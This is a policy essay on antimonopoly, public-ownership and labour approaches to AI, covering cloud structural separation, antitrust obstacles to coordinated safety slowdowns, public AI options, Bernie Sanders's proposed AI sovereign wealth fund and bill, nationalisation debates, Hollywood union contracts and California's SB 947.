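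Their model is the law of railways, telephones and other networks. Structural separation would bar a cloud company from owning businesses higher in the stack. In 1906, Congress similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they had an interest in, so that they would have no reason to mistreat other shippers.

Under milder equal-access rules, a cloud company could still own a model, but it would have to serve all customers, including its own model business, on the same published terms. Regulators could also limit prices. Developers of large models could face the same duty towards companies that build apps on those models.

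Interoperability rules would make it easier to switch AI developers. Telephone companies have to let customers keep their numbers when they change carriers. Similarly, a common interface for AI models could let an app replace one developer's model with another's without a rewrite. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that the rules could require competitors to train a shared model while each keeps its own data, so that no company gets all the benefit of its users' data.

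They would make an exception for chips and data centres. Designing the two together may bring real technical benefits, so they would hold off on splitting those layers and rely on milder rules. They also support public options and doubt that open-source models alone can solve the problem, since those models run on the same chips and clouds.

### A cloud company that also owns a model

An invented example shows what each rule would do. A cloud company spends $7 on the computing for a thousand answers and charges customers $10 for it. Its own model business spends another $2, so a thousand answers cost the company $9 in total. A start-up that rents the same cloud is better at building models and has only $1 of other costs. But it pays $10 for computing, so its total is $11.

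The cloud company now sells a thousand answers for $10.50 and makes $1.50. The start-up would lose 50 cents at that price, and it eventually closes even though it was the more efficient developer. Lawyers call this a price squeeze. In a 2009 case about internet service, the Supreme Court ruled that a company with no duty to supply its rivals does not break antitrust law by squeezing them, as long as its retail price is not below cost.

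The squeeze also costs the cloud company money, because it would have made $3 by selling computing to the start-up and makes only $1.50 by taking the sale itself. Some economists therefore doubt that a monopolist gains from taking over a neighbouring market. The squeeze pays off only if the company can raise its price once the start-up is gone. At $13, for example, it would make $4 on every thousand answers.

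Under structural separation, the model business would have to pay $10 for computing like everyone else. Its costs would be $12, so the start-up would win at any price between $11 and $12. The cloud company would make $3 whichever of them got the customer, so it would have no reason to favour either.

An equal-access rule would make the cloud company charge its own model business $10 as well. On paper, the model business would then lose $1.50 at the squeeze price, but the parent company would still make $1.50 overall and could tolerate the loss. A regulator would have to inspect the accounts to prove the squeeze. Narechania and Sitaraman think equal access is often second best, partly because an official can see whether a company owns a model much more easily than whether it treats its own model fairly.

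With interoperability, the start-up could move to another cloud. If a competitor charged $8 for the same computing, the start-up's costs would fall to $9 and it could survive the squeeze. But the rule would do little in a shortage like the one in 2023, when other clouds had no spare chips.

Separation also has a serious drawback that the example leaves out. FTC staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing for the developers in their study. A strict ban on cloud companies owning shares in developers would have deprived OpenAI and Anthropic of billions of dollars, and might have left Google, which can pay for its own models, with fewer rivals. Extending the ban to Google's own models would avoid this, but would mean breaking up one of the most capable AI developers in the world.

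### Does competition make AI more dangerous?

Khan argues that monopolies are good at small improvements, while breakthroughs usually come from outsiders in competitive markets. She told Krugman that Google employees had produced the central idea behind today's AI, but that people had to leave the company for it to get enough attention. In her February 2025 essay, she also used Boeing as a warning. The government let Boeing buy its last American rival in the 1990s, and Khan thinks the lack of competition probably contributed to later failures of its aircraft.

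This is a good answer to people who think large companies are holding AI back, but not to those who fear that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to control. Someone with that fear could accept all of Khan's evidence and still conclude that a slow-moving monopoly would be safer. Khan treats DeepSeek as a benefit of competition, but for them it illustrates the problem, because efficient methods also make powerful AI cheaper for people who would misuse it.

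*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, offers theoretical support for their view. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which also gives the teams their reason to race.

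Antimonopoly rules could weaken that assumption. If the first company to build a better model had to offer it to everyone on equal terms, and customers could easily switch to the next one, the company would gain less from finishing a few months early. The rules therefore help more companies enter the race but reduce the prize for winning it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI.

The effect of antitrust policy also depends on the rule. Equal access to cloud computing would probably speed up AI development by giving more developers the chips to train large models. It could also make it harder for a cloud company to turn away a customer that looked dangerous, unless the law made an exception for safety. A ban on cloud companies' investments in AI developers might slow development by cutting off the largest source of money, so someone worried about speed could support the ban and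 oppose equal access.

Concentration creates its own safety problems. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine many hospitals relying on a single diagnostic model with a flaw that makes wrong answers look plausible. Every hospital would make the same mistake, and none could switch to a better model. They have similar concerns about armed forces that depend on one model. Competition would reduce this kind of risk, but would not help if any of the competing models could cause a disaster alone.

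A monopoly might not be careful either. It would have less need to hurry, but it would also have more money to resist regulation, and fewer customers could punish it by leaving. People who want slower development would have to trust its owners or find a government strong enough to control it. When a few companies are already racing each other, concentration doesn't even slow development.

### Agreements to slow down

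Developers could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but antitrust law may prevent this. If several companies promised not to build models above a certain level for a year, a court might see competitors agreeing to hold back a better product, as a cartel does. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers was needed to prevent unsafe work.

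The comparison is inexact, because the engineers had restricted competition on price, and courts are more lenient towards many agreements on technical standards. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), the legal researchers Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined ways AI companies could cooperate on safety, mostly under European law. They thought some could conflict with competition law, but that careful design could reduce the problem.

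The question became urgent in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed that developers use that measure in shared safety standards. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

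Altman and Brockman also used an argument that Khan might have made. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They want companies to compete below a limit that the companies have helped set.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He described Pachocki's plan as one in which developers would "individually" adopt common limits and would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

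The main American law against cartels covers agreements, so an AI developer that sets its own limit does not break it, even if a rival then chooses the same one. But a company that fears losing the race will want to know that its rivals will stop too. The more firmly the companies reassure each other, the better the limits would work and the more they would look like an agreement.

Sharing data raises a related problem. Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Publishing them raises less suspicion than exchanging them privately, because customers and regulators can see them too. But publication may still make development less safe, since Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams could take more risks when they knew more about one another's progress.

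Kaplan also warned that the measure covers only the first stage of training. A limit would therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Cartels have the same difficulty, because companies that agree not to compete on price often compete on something else.

Developers could reduce their legal risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Congress could go further and exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Antimonopoly writers have reason to be wary of such an exemption, given Bedoya's suspicion that talk of extinction was an excuse for a cartel.

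A limit on the most capable models would give smaller companies time to catch up, so it would not always help the leaders. It would protect them if no other company could afford the safeguards needed to go further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that critics feared Altman's earlier plan for an international body to certify AI companies would lead to this kind of capture.

A narrow exemption could meet some of these objections. It could cover tests and limits on dangerous abilities but not prices, wages or customers, let small developers help write the terms, and expire unless Congress renewed it. But government officials would have to supervise the agreement, and Khan worries that the largest companies have too much influence over the White House.

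If a law set the same limit for everyone, companies would not need an antitrust exemption, because obeying a statute is not forming a cartel. The law would also bind developers that refused to sign a voluntary agreement. This fits the 1934 decision on harmful competition that Khan cited. That decision let the FTC ban candy makers from selling sweets to children through a kind of lottery, so the companies did not have to agree among themselves to stop.

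In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta also asked the US government to help develop a plan for a slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. An American law could bind all four companies, but slowing DeepSeek's work in China would require an international agreement.

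## Public options, public shareholding and nationalisation

Antitrust law and network rules leave AI companies in private hands. Other people on the left want governments to own some of the technology, and their proposals range from a shared supercomputer for universities to a state takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The word "nationalisation" can cover much of this range. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes all of these measures on free-market grounds, counts government shareholdings as "soft" nationalisation and outright ownership as "hard". Others use "soft nationalisation" for a system in which officials are stationed in a private lab and can stop its work.

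### Five kinds of public control

The most modest proposal is for a government to buy or rent computers and let researchers use them. A public body can also train its own model and offer it to agencies or citizens. Sitaraman calls such services public options because they are available alongside private ones, as public libraries are alongside bookshops.

Utility-style regulation mostly leaves ownership unchanged but sets terms for private companies through structural separation, equal-access rules and limits on foreign ownership. With a public shareholding, the state owns part of a private company and may vote on how managers run it. With full nationalisation, the government owns the labs or directs their work.

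| Proposal | Who owns it | Who decides | Could it slow or stop dangerous development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing for researchers | A government or university, or a company that rents machines to them | The body that shares out computer time | No, though it can support safety research |
| Publicly built model | A public body | Its managers and the officials who fund it | It can hold back only its own model |
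| Utility-style regulation | Private investors | Company managers, on a regulator's terms | Not by design, since the rules are about fair access |
| Public shareholding | The state and private investors | Managers and directors, who answer to both | Only if the public has enough votes and its representatives want to |
| State control of the labs | The state, or private investors under its direction | The government | Yes, within its own territory, but it could also speed development up |

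### The case for a public option

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue that the American government should build data centres, organise public data, train models and hire many more AI specialists, while regulating private AI companies as utilities. Pascal worked at the White House for seven years, and the paper is aimed at officials who think the United States must rely on its largest technology companies to stay ahead of China.

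They worry most about dependence. Their example is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, which Ukraine's army used in its war with Russia, but which Musk withheld from one attack. A government that bought all its AI from two or three companies would give their owners similar power over its policies. It would probably also overpay, as governments often do for weapons. Even a public model used only by government agencies would help, because the agencies could do the work themselves when private offers were poor.

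Sitaraman and Pascal also expect a public lab to work on different problems from those companies work on. Technology companies have spent billions of dollars working out which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. They also have weak incentives to fund safety research, because it benefits everyone but earns its sponsor little. Government scientists would need their own advanced models to do this research well.

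Most boldly, they would prefer the first users of a superintelligent system, if one ever appeared, to be public employees in a classified facility, because company engineers would be under pressure to release it. The government has guarded nuclear weapons and disease samples for decades. But a public lab would have the system first only if the law stopped companies from going further, or if the lab were ahead of every company, which would take far more money than governments have spent so far.

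### What governments have built

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, found four approaches to public AI around the world. Many countries mix them.

With outsourced provision, a government gets its AI from private companies. India arranged access to more than 18,000 AI chips from ten companies, which keep the chips and rent them out at a discount for an initial three years. Outsourcing is quick, but officials learn little about the technology, and the contracts can strengthen companies that already dominate. India's programme also favours the lowest bidder, so companies have a reason to offer old chips.

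Networked collaboration relies on universities and nonprofits. New York State helps fund Empire AI, a computing centre at the University at Buffalo, and leaves technical decisions largely to researchers. Such networks are easy to start because the universities already exist, but they struggle to compete with companies for staff and equipment.

Sitaraman and Parek call the Chinese and Emirati approach state-corporate fusion. The state invests in AI companies and steers them, which gives officials much more control over the industry. But members of the Emirates' royal families can invest in AI privately while running government agencies, so it is hard to tell whether their decisions serve the public or their own investments.

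Under the public-options approach, a government builds and runs the service itself. Japan's ABCI computing system, for example, is open to businesses as well as public researchers. Sitaraman and Parek think this approach does most to build government expertise and competition, but it needs steady funding, which can be uncertain. Britain put £500 million into AI supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge, then cut funding for later projects after the 2024 election.

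The main American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), has so far relied on outsourcing. Its pilot gives researchers computing power, data and models, but companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic donated most of these. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, began looking for an organisation to run a permanent version.

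A California law of September 2025 created a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. The law provided no money and made even the planning depend on a later budget.

Switzerland has a working public AI model, Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre trained it on a public supercomputer and released it in September 2025. They published the data and training code as well as the weights, so outsiders can study how they made it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, about as many as the LLaMA model that Meta trained in 2023.

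These sums are small compared with private spending. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The task force's budget for NAIRR is about $430 million a year, which the cloud companies were borrowing roughly every 13 hours. To match a tenth of their borrowing, a government would need $30 billion a year, more than NASA's budget.

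A few hundred million dollars a year can still pay for useful work. Researchers could look for flaws in models that companies have released, and train models for languages that companies neglect. Agencies could handle sensitive records without sending them to a private company, and their staff would learn enough to tell when a contractor was overcharging. But a public option of this size could not compete at the frontier, and its staff would not be the first to see the most dangerous systems.

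### Could the state do the work?

More money would not solve every problem. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that a sense of mission will attract people who cost less than consultants, but the few engineers who can train a frontier model can earn far more at a company than in government. The Department of Energy runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, which private companies designed and built, and this suggests that the state need not do everything itself. Someone who admires that programme might prefer better partnerships to a separate public supply chain.

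Sitaraman and Pascal reply that government looks incapable because it has outsourced so much, and that one purpose of the plan is to hire experts. They cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, which sped up Covid-19 vaccine development. These examples show that the government can organise very difficult projects, but they are weaker evidence that it can do without contractors, who built the Apollo spacecraft and made the vaccines.

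Some on the left share this doubt. Tortorici and Scholz (2026), in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, complain that calls to "reclaim the state" expect too much of exhausted public agencies that already depend on private contractors. The problem is partly circular, since an agency needs skilled staff to supervise contractors but loses those staff when it outsources the work. A modest public computing programme might solve this by training staff before anyone asks them to run a frontier lab.

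### Sanders's plan for half the stock

Bernie Sanders proposes giving the public a share of the existing AI companies rather than building a rival to them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (June 2026), he argued that developers had made their models from books, songs, journalism and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He compared this store of knowledge to oil. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund created with oil revenue, and Norway's oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion.

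In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects to this comparison, pointing out that those governments already owned or controlled the resource. Humanity's writing belongs to many individual authors or to nobody, and much of it comes from outside the United States. Sanders's argument is a good reason for AI companies to owe somebody something, but it does not show that they owe it all to the American public.

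His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots or large models. A model counts as large if training it took at least 10^25 calculations. Switzerland's national model, Apertus, would fall below that threshold, since it took about 6 × 10^24 by a common rule of thumb (six calculations per parameter for each fragment of training text). The tax would reach beyond AI labs to companies such as Nvidia, Dell and Tesla, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The proposed payment is actually $1,000 a year, not $1,000 a month as in the headline.

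A company would pay the tax by giving the Treasury enough new shares to own half of the company. A company with 100 shares would therefore issue another 100. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. If the company later issued more shares to staff or investors, it would owe the Treasury the same number, so the public would keep its half.

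The bill would give companies with other lines of business 90 days to separate them from AI. It would also forbid companies with any other business from holding an AI company. Read literally, this would require Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic, which the FTC's study of their partnership did not bring about.

Opponents would probably challenge the tax in court as a seizure of property. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that governments may collect taxes in goods as well as money, and cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland take a tax in oyster shells. The case is a precedent for the form of payment, but judges might treat taking half of a business differently from taking some of its shells.

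### What half of Anthropic would pay

Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Half of that is about $875 billion, or about $2,500 per US resident.

The fund would keep the shares, so residents would not receive $2,500. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs. For the Anthropic shares alone, that would be about $44 billion, or $125 a person. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the whole fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. Congress could send the money directly to residents or spend it on health care, education, housing and the environment. It could not use the fund to rescue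 a failing AI company.

It is less clear where the cash would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and that Sanders said company dividends would supply the money. But companies normally pay private shareholders the same dividend on each share. To send the Treasury $44 billion, Anthropic would have to pay out $88 billion, half of it to its other owners. All the companies together would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Bloomberg expected financiers to invest about that much in the whole industry in 2026, according to Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

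Many of these companies have yet to make a profit. When reporters raised this, Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). He is right that the public would not have paid for the shares, but if Congress had promised people housing or health care from the fund, they could lose those benefits.

### Who would vote the public's shares

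A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint members for five years, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. The bill reserves seats for people with experience in labour, AI, privacy, public safety and the management of large funds. Minority party leaders would have no list, so a party that controlled Congress and the White House would have a lot of influence over all seven seats.

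The commission would also choose as many of each company's directors as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. Sanders told reporters that this would give the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority of shareholders. To pass one, it would need some of the other shareholders to agree or fail to vote, which might happen in practice. The larger problem is that shareholders rarely vote on whether to train or release a model. If a board split evenly over whether to halt a training run, the managers could carry on with it.

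A rule against collusion might make a general slowdown harder still. The commission may not use its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave, or in a way that has that effect. If it told its directors at OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models for the same six months, other shareholders could say that it had broken the rule. If it delayed only one company's model, the other company would take the lead.

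The commission's staff would also be at a disadvantage, because the bill limits their pay to a level of the federal scale below $200,000 a year while they oversee some of the richest companies in the world. Commissioners could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. That rule would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it might discourage people who know the industry from joining.

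The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, but some of its targets liked part of the idea. Sam Altman told Sanders that the public should own shares in AI companies, but not half the shares, and OpenAI had already made its own proposal for a public wealth fund. President Trump has also talked about government stakes.

### Would a state that lives on AI dividends slow AI down?

A government that pays for housing and health care with income from AI companies has a reason to keep those companies growing. This is a serious problem for anyone who supports the Sanders fund because they want AI to slow down.

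The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who share many of Senator Sanders's aims, made a similar objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. They argued that public ownership would tie the public interest to corporate profit and encourage the government to remove regulations that hinder the companies. They would rather public institutions built and ran their own models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026).

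If regulators wanted to delay the next generation of models for a year and AI shares fell by 20% as a result, the $7 trillion fund would be worth $5.6 trillion. If the shares stayed at that level, the amount Congress could spend each year would drop from $350 billion to $280 billion, and the annual payment to each resident would drop from about $1,000 to about $800. A family of four would lose about $800 a year, and constituents would complain to every member of Congress.

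Something similar has happened with tobacco. In a 1998 settlement, cigarette companies agreed to pay most American states every year. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003 before it could appeal a verdict, dozens of state attorneys general supported a smaller bond, because a bankrupt company might stop paying. The states continued to tax and restrict smoking, so the payments did not lead them to protect the companies in every case.

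Norway is better protected from this problem than the United States would be under the Sanders bill. Its fund invests oil revenue in thousands of companies abroad, so the fund's value no longer depends mainly on Norwegian oil. The American fund would hold only AI companies. Sanders wants it to provide both a reliable income and control over AI, but diversifying to make the income more reliable would mean selling AI shares and giving up the votes that come with them.

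The fund's supporters have some good replies. The government already depends on AI, because the companies and their workers pay taxes and AI shares make up about a third of the American stock market, according to Jacobin. Under the bill, the public's directors would also have to put safety and workers ahead of profit. Reason criticises the plan for this, arguing that companies that act against their financial interests would have little to pay into the fund. Schneier and Nathan Sanders have the opposite concern, that the government would protect the companies' profits. Which concern proved right would depend on who sat on the commission and how badly Congress needed the money that year.

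Bernie Sanders's later bill to ban superintelligence would partly address this objection, because the commission would not have to vote against its own income to stop the most dangerous work. But Congress could repeal the ban, and Congress would also be spending the dividends. It would be safer to save the money at first, or to spend it only on one-off payments that nobody came to rely on. The objection applies much more strongly to funding everyday services from AI shares than to owning the shares.

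### Taking over the labs

Someone who worries about dividends might want the state to take more control. If AI companies neglect safety because they are racing one another, a government that ran all the American labs could order them to stop racing. It could place officials in each lab with the power to stop dangerous work, as it stations inspectors at weapons factories. Or it could restrict frontier development to one public laboratory whose charter put safety before revenue. Either arrangement would make it easier for the United States to promise China a slowdown and let inspectors verify it.

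A public laboratory would not have to pay a dividend, so fewer voters would have a direct stake in its growth. It would still have to defend its budget, and the military would probably want its products. If scientists do not know how to make a very capable model do what they intend, it would also make little difference to that problem whether they worked for Anthropic or the Department of Energy.

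Other arguments for nationalisation have little to do with safety. Dustin Guastella argues in Jacobin that the public built AI and should own it, and that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry when its bubble bursts, they should get the companies in return. In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders took a similar position in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Investors have not rejected Anthropic so far, and its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading.

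Some socialists think the half stake in the Sanders plan is too little. Ben Burgis argues for going beyond it in *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (Jacobin, 2026), and Workers' Voice (2026), a socialist group, asks why billionaires should keep any of the companies. They have a point about control, since a government with full ownership could stop a training run without winning over private shareholders. But it would have no private owners to share the blame or to warn it publicly about a mistake.

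### Socialists against nationalisation

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that investors fund AI to cheapen workers' knowledge, and rejects the idea that AI is a neutral tool whose profits the state can share out. People with rare skills can bargain for better wages, but they lose that power when a machine can supply the same knowledge for less. A public owner could refuse to sell products that replace workers, and the Sanders bill lists worker welfare among its goals. But if those products earned most of the money, the fund would be paying people out of what employers saved on their wages.

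Other socialists object to who would control a nationalised company. Meyerson (2026) recalls Michael Harrington, the founder of the Democratic Socialists of America, saying that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the real test is whether they can socialise it. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that the people whose lives AI changes should have real power over it, and that nationalisation alone would deepen AI's worst harms under the current administration. It also cites Cecilia Rikap, who wants international, democratic control and calls American nationalisation a "nationalist trap" because data from the rest of the world also powers the models.

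Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) suggests purpose trusts, which hold a company on behalf of a stated aim instead of a group of owners. Different trusts could pursue different aims, so no single government would control them all. That would limit abuse but would not end a race, since trusts with good aims could still compete. In 2023 Anthropic gave a trust of this kind the power to choose some of the company's directors, and the company has remained a leading competitor.

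These objections lead to different policies. Opponents of AI as such could support a ban, while Rikap's argument points towards new international institutions. But all the objections weaken the assumption that a left-wing government should want to own the labs simply because it distrusts their present owners.

### Abuse of power and a public race

Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the American government has spied on civil-rights leaders and collected data on its citizens in bulk. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. Independent oversight has become harder to guarantee since they wrote in 2024, because the Supreme Court has given the president more power to fire the heads of independent agencies. The Sanders bill would let a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the courts might not uphold that protection.

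Supporters of nationalisation can reply that private ownership does not prevent the president from interfering. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Supporters would rather have Congress write rules for public control than leave that control to the White House. But a private company can turn down a contract, sue the government or warn the public, all of which would be difficult for a state laboratory. Anyone who fears abuse by the state has good reason to want at least some capable AI outside its control.

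Sitaraman and Pascal expect Congress and the press to hold the public scientists in their proposed classified facility to account, but secrecy would keep reporters out and leave most members of Congress knowing very little. The scientists might then face less outside scrutiny than a company that sells its model to millions of people who can test it.

A public lab could also make the race worse. Sitaraman and Pascal call for a "sprint" to build public AI alongside private AI, partly to compete with China. If the government built a frontier model while companies continued to build theirs, it would add another competitor. If it instead took over every American lab, it would avoid adding a domestic competitor, but officials who thought China was close behind might push the combined lab to go faster, with more money than any company has.

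The Manhattan Project is a warning as well as an example of what the state can do. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

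A legislature could reduce this risk by giving a public lab a narrower job from the start. The lab could test other developers' models and study how to control them, but not train anything more capable than what already exists. Such a lab would cost much less than a frontier developer and would not add to the race. The government would still need a law to stop companies from training more capable models.

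## Labour and civil-rights approaches to AI

Unions and civil-rights groups work mainly on harm from existing software, such as the loss of a job or a flat. A law against training more capable models would not help people who have already been harmed in this way. Unions ask who decides how an employer uses AI and who keeps the money it saves. Civil-rights groups look at automated decisions that deny people jobs, housing, credit or liberty, especially when those decisions disproportionately harm people of one race, sex or age.

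Labour and civil-rights concerns overlap but are not the same. A union would fight software that sets the same exhausting pace for every warehouse worker, even if it broke no discrimination law. Software that rejects older applicants harms people the company's unions don't represent, because they don't work there yet.

### What unions want

Delegates at the AFL-CIO's June convention passed *Resolution 7* (2026), which demands that public and private employers bargain over the development and deployment of AI. It also calls for protective laws in every state, a stronger safety net and policies that let workers share in the economic gains, though it doesn't specify how large that share should be. The AI Now Institute is also concerned that employers can use AI and detailed personal data to adjust the pay they offer each worker.

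The AFL-CIO's *Introduction* to its AI principles proposes that employers get workers' consent before collecting data about them. A human would review automated decisions, and workers could appeal those about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Workers could also use their professional judgement to override the software without being punished, which matters most in jobs such as nursing, where mistakes can be fatal.

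Unions can win some AI protections through contracts, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reported that lax federal oversight was pushing them to try. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so the AFL-CIO needs legislation to protect the rest.

Its leaders oppose the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez support, even though the bill contains labour conditions, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Construction unions expect data centres to provide well-paid work for their members.

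### The writers' and actors' contracts

Hollywood's unions won the best-known American contract terms on AI in 2023, after writers and actors went on strike. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) got the studios to agree that AI is not a writer, so a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated script must treat the writer as its first author and can't pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers, and can't require writers to use AI. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent.

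These terms let studios experiment with AI but remove one financial reason to do so, because they can no longer pay a writer less by starting with an AI-written draft.

The actors' 2023 contract dealt mainly with digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. Studios need an actor's consent to make and use one. If a studio makes a replica during a job and uses it for extra scenes in the same film, it generally has to pay for the days the actor would have worked. For wholly synthetic performers, the studio had only to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Under the stricter 2026 contract, producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital replica of one, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Union leaders expect this to keep AI actors rare, but much will depend on how arbitrators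 interpret "significant".

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the studios did not settle in 2023 whether studios could let developers train AI on writers' scripts. According to the WGA, their contract has since May 2026 required a studio that licenses scripts for training a commercial system to notify the guild, which can then ask to discuss payment for the writers. The contract still binds only the studios, so the guild has to rely on copyright law if a developer copies scripts without a licence. In October 2026, the guild filed a brief supporting The New York Times in the newspaper's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

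### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has tried to give workers without a union some of the same protection. In 2025 its legislature passed SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. The bill would also have banned software that inferred a worker's religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. According to HR Dive, he objected that the bill put "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools.

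State Senator Jerry McNerney returned with a narrower bill, SB 947. It passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, sets out what an employer must do when software, such as a program that tracks warehouse workers' speed, recommends dismissing someone. The employer can't act on the recommendation alone. If it relies mainly on the software, a person must first corroborate the recommendation with the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, the employer can't use it. An employer that goes ahead with the dismissal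 must tell the worker in writing that it relied mainly on software, and describe the worker's own data on request.

According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), McNerney dropped provisions from early versions that let workers sue for damages and obtain 12 months of their own data. He also dropped coverage of "deactivation", the term app companies use for cutting off a driver. The final law leaves enforcement to the state labor commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage, although the commissioner can also seek to get a worker's job back. The main duties apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on software, so some employers will say that it was one factor among several, and few workers will be able to prove otherwise.

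Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides other protections, which gives them something to trade in negotiations. Newsom signed three related bills the same day. One restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions, and another, SB 951, requires employers to say in advance notices of mass layoffs if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). For people who suspect that companies support only the rules that suit them, that opposition is some evidence that these two bills were not written to suit companies.

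### Could AI destroy nearly 100 million jobs?

Notice of layoffs matters more if layoffs come on the scale Bernie Sanders has predicted. In October 2025 the minority staff he leads on the Senate's health, education and labour committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, which estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs, roughly six in ten, within ten years. The estimate included 89% of jobs in fast food and counter service, 64% in accounting and 47% in truck driving.

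The staff produced these figures by having ChatGPT estimate how much of each job machines could replace, based on federal descriptions of occupations. They acknowledged that the results were uncertain, but the method cannot support even a rough forecast of job losses. A chatbot's estimate of whether a machine could do a task leaves out what the machine would cost, whether customers would accept it and what new work people might do instead. A different prompt might also have produced a very different total.

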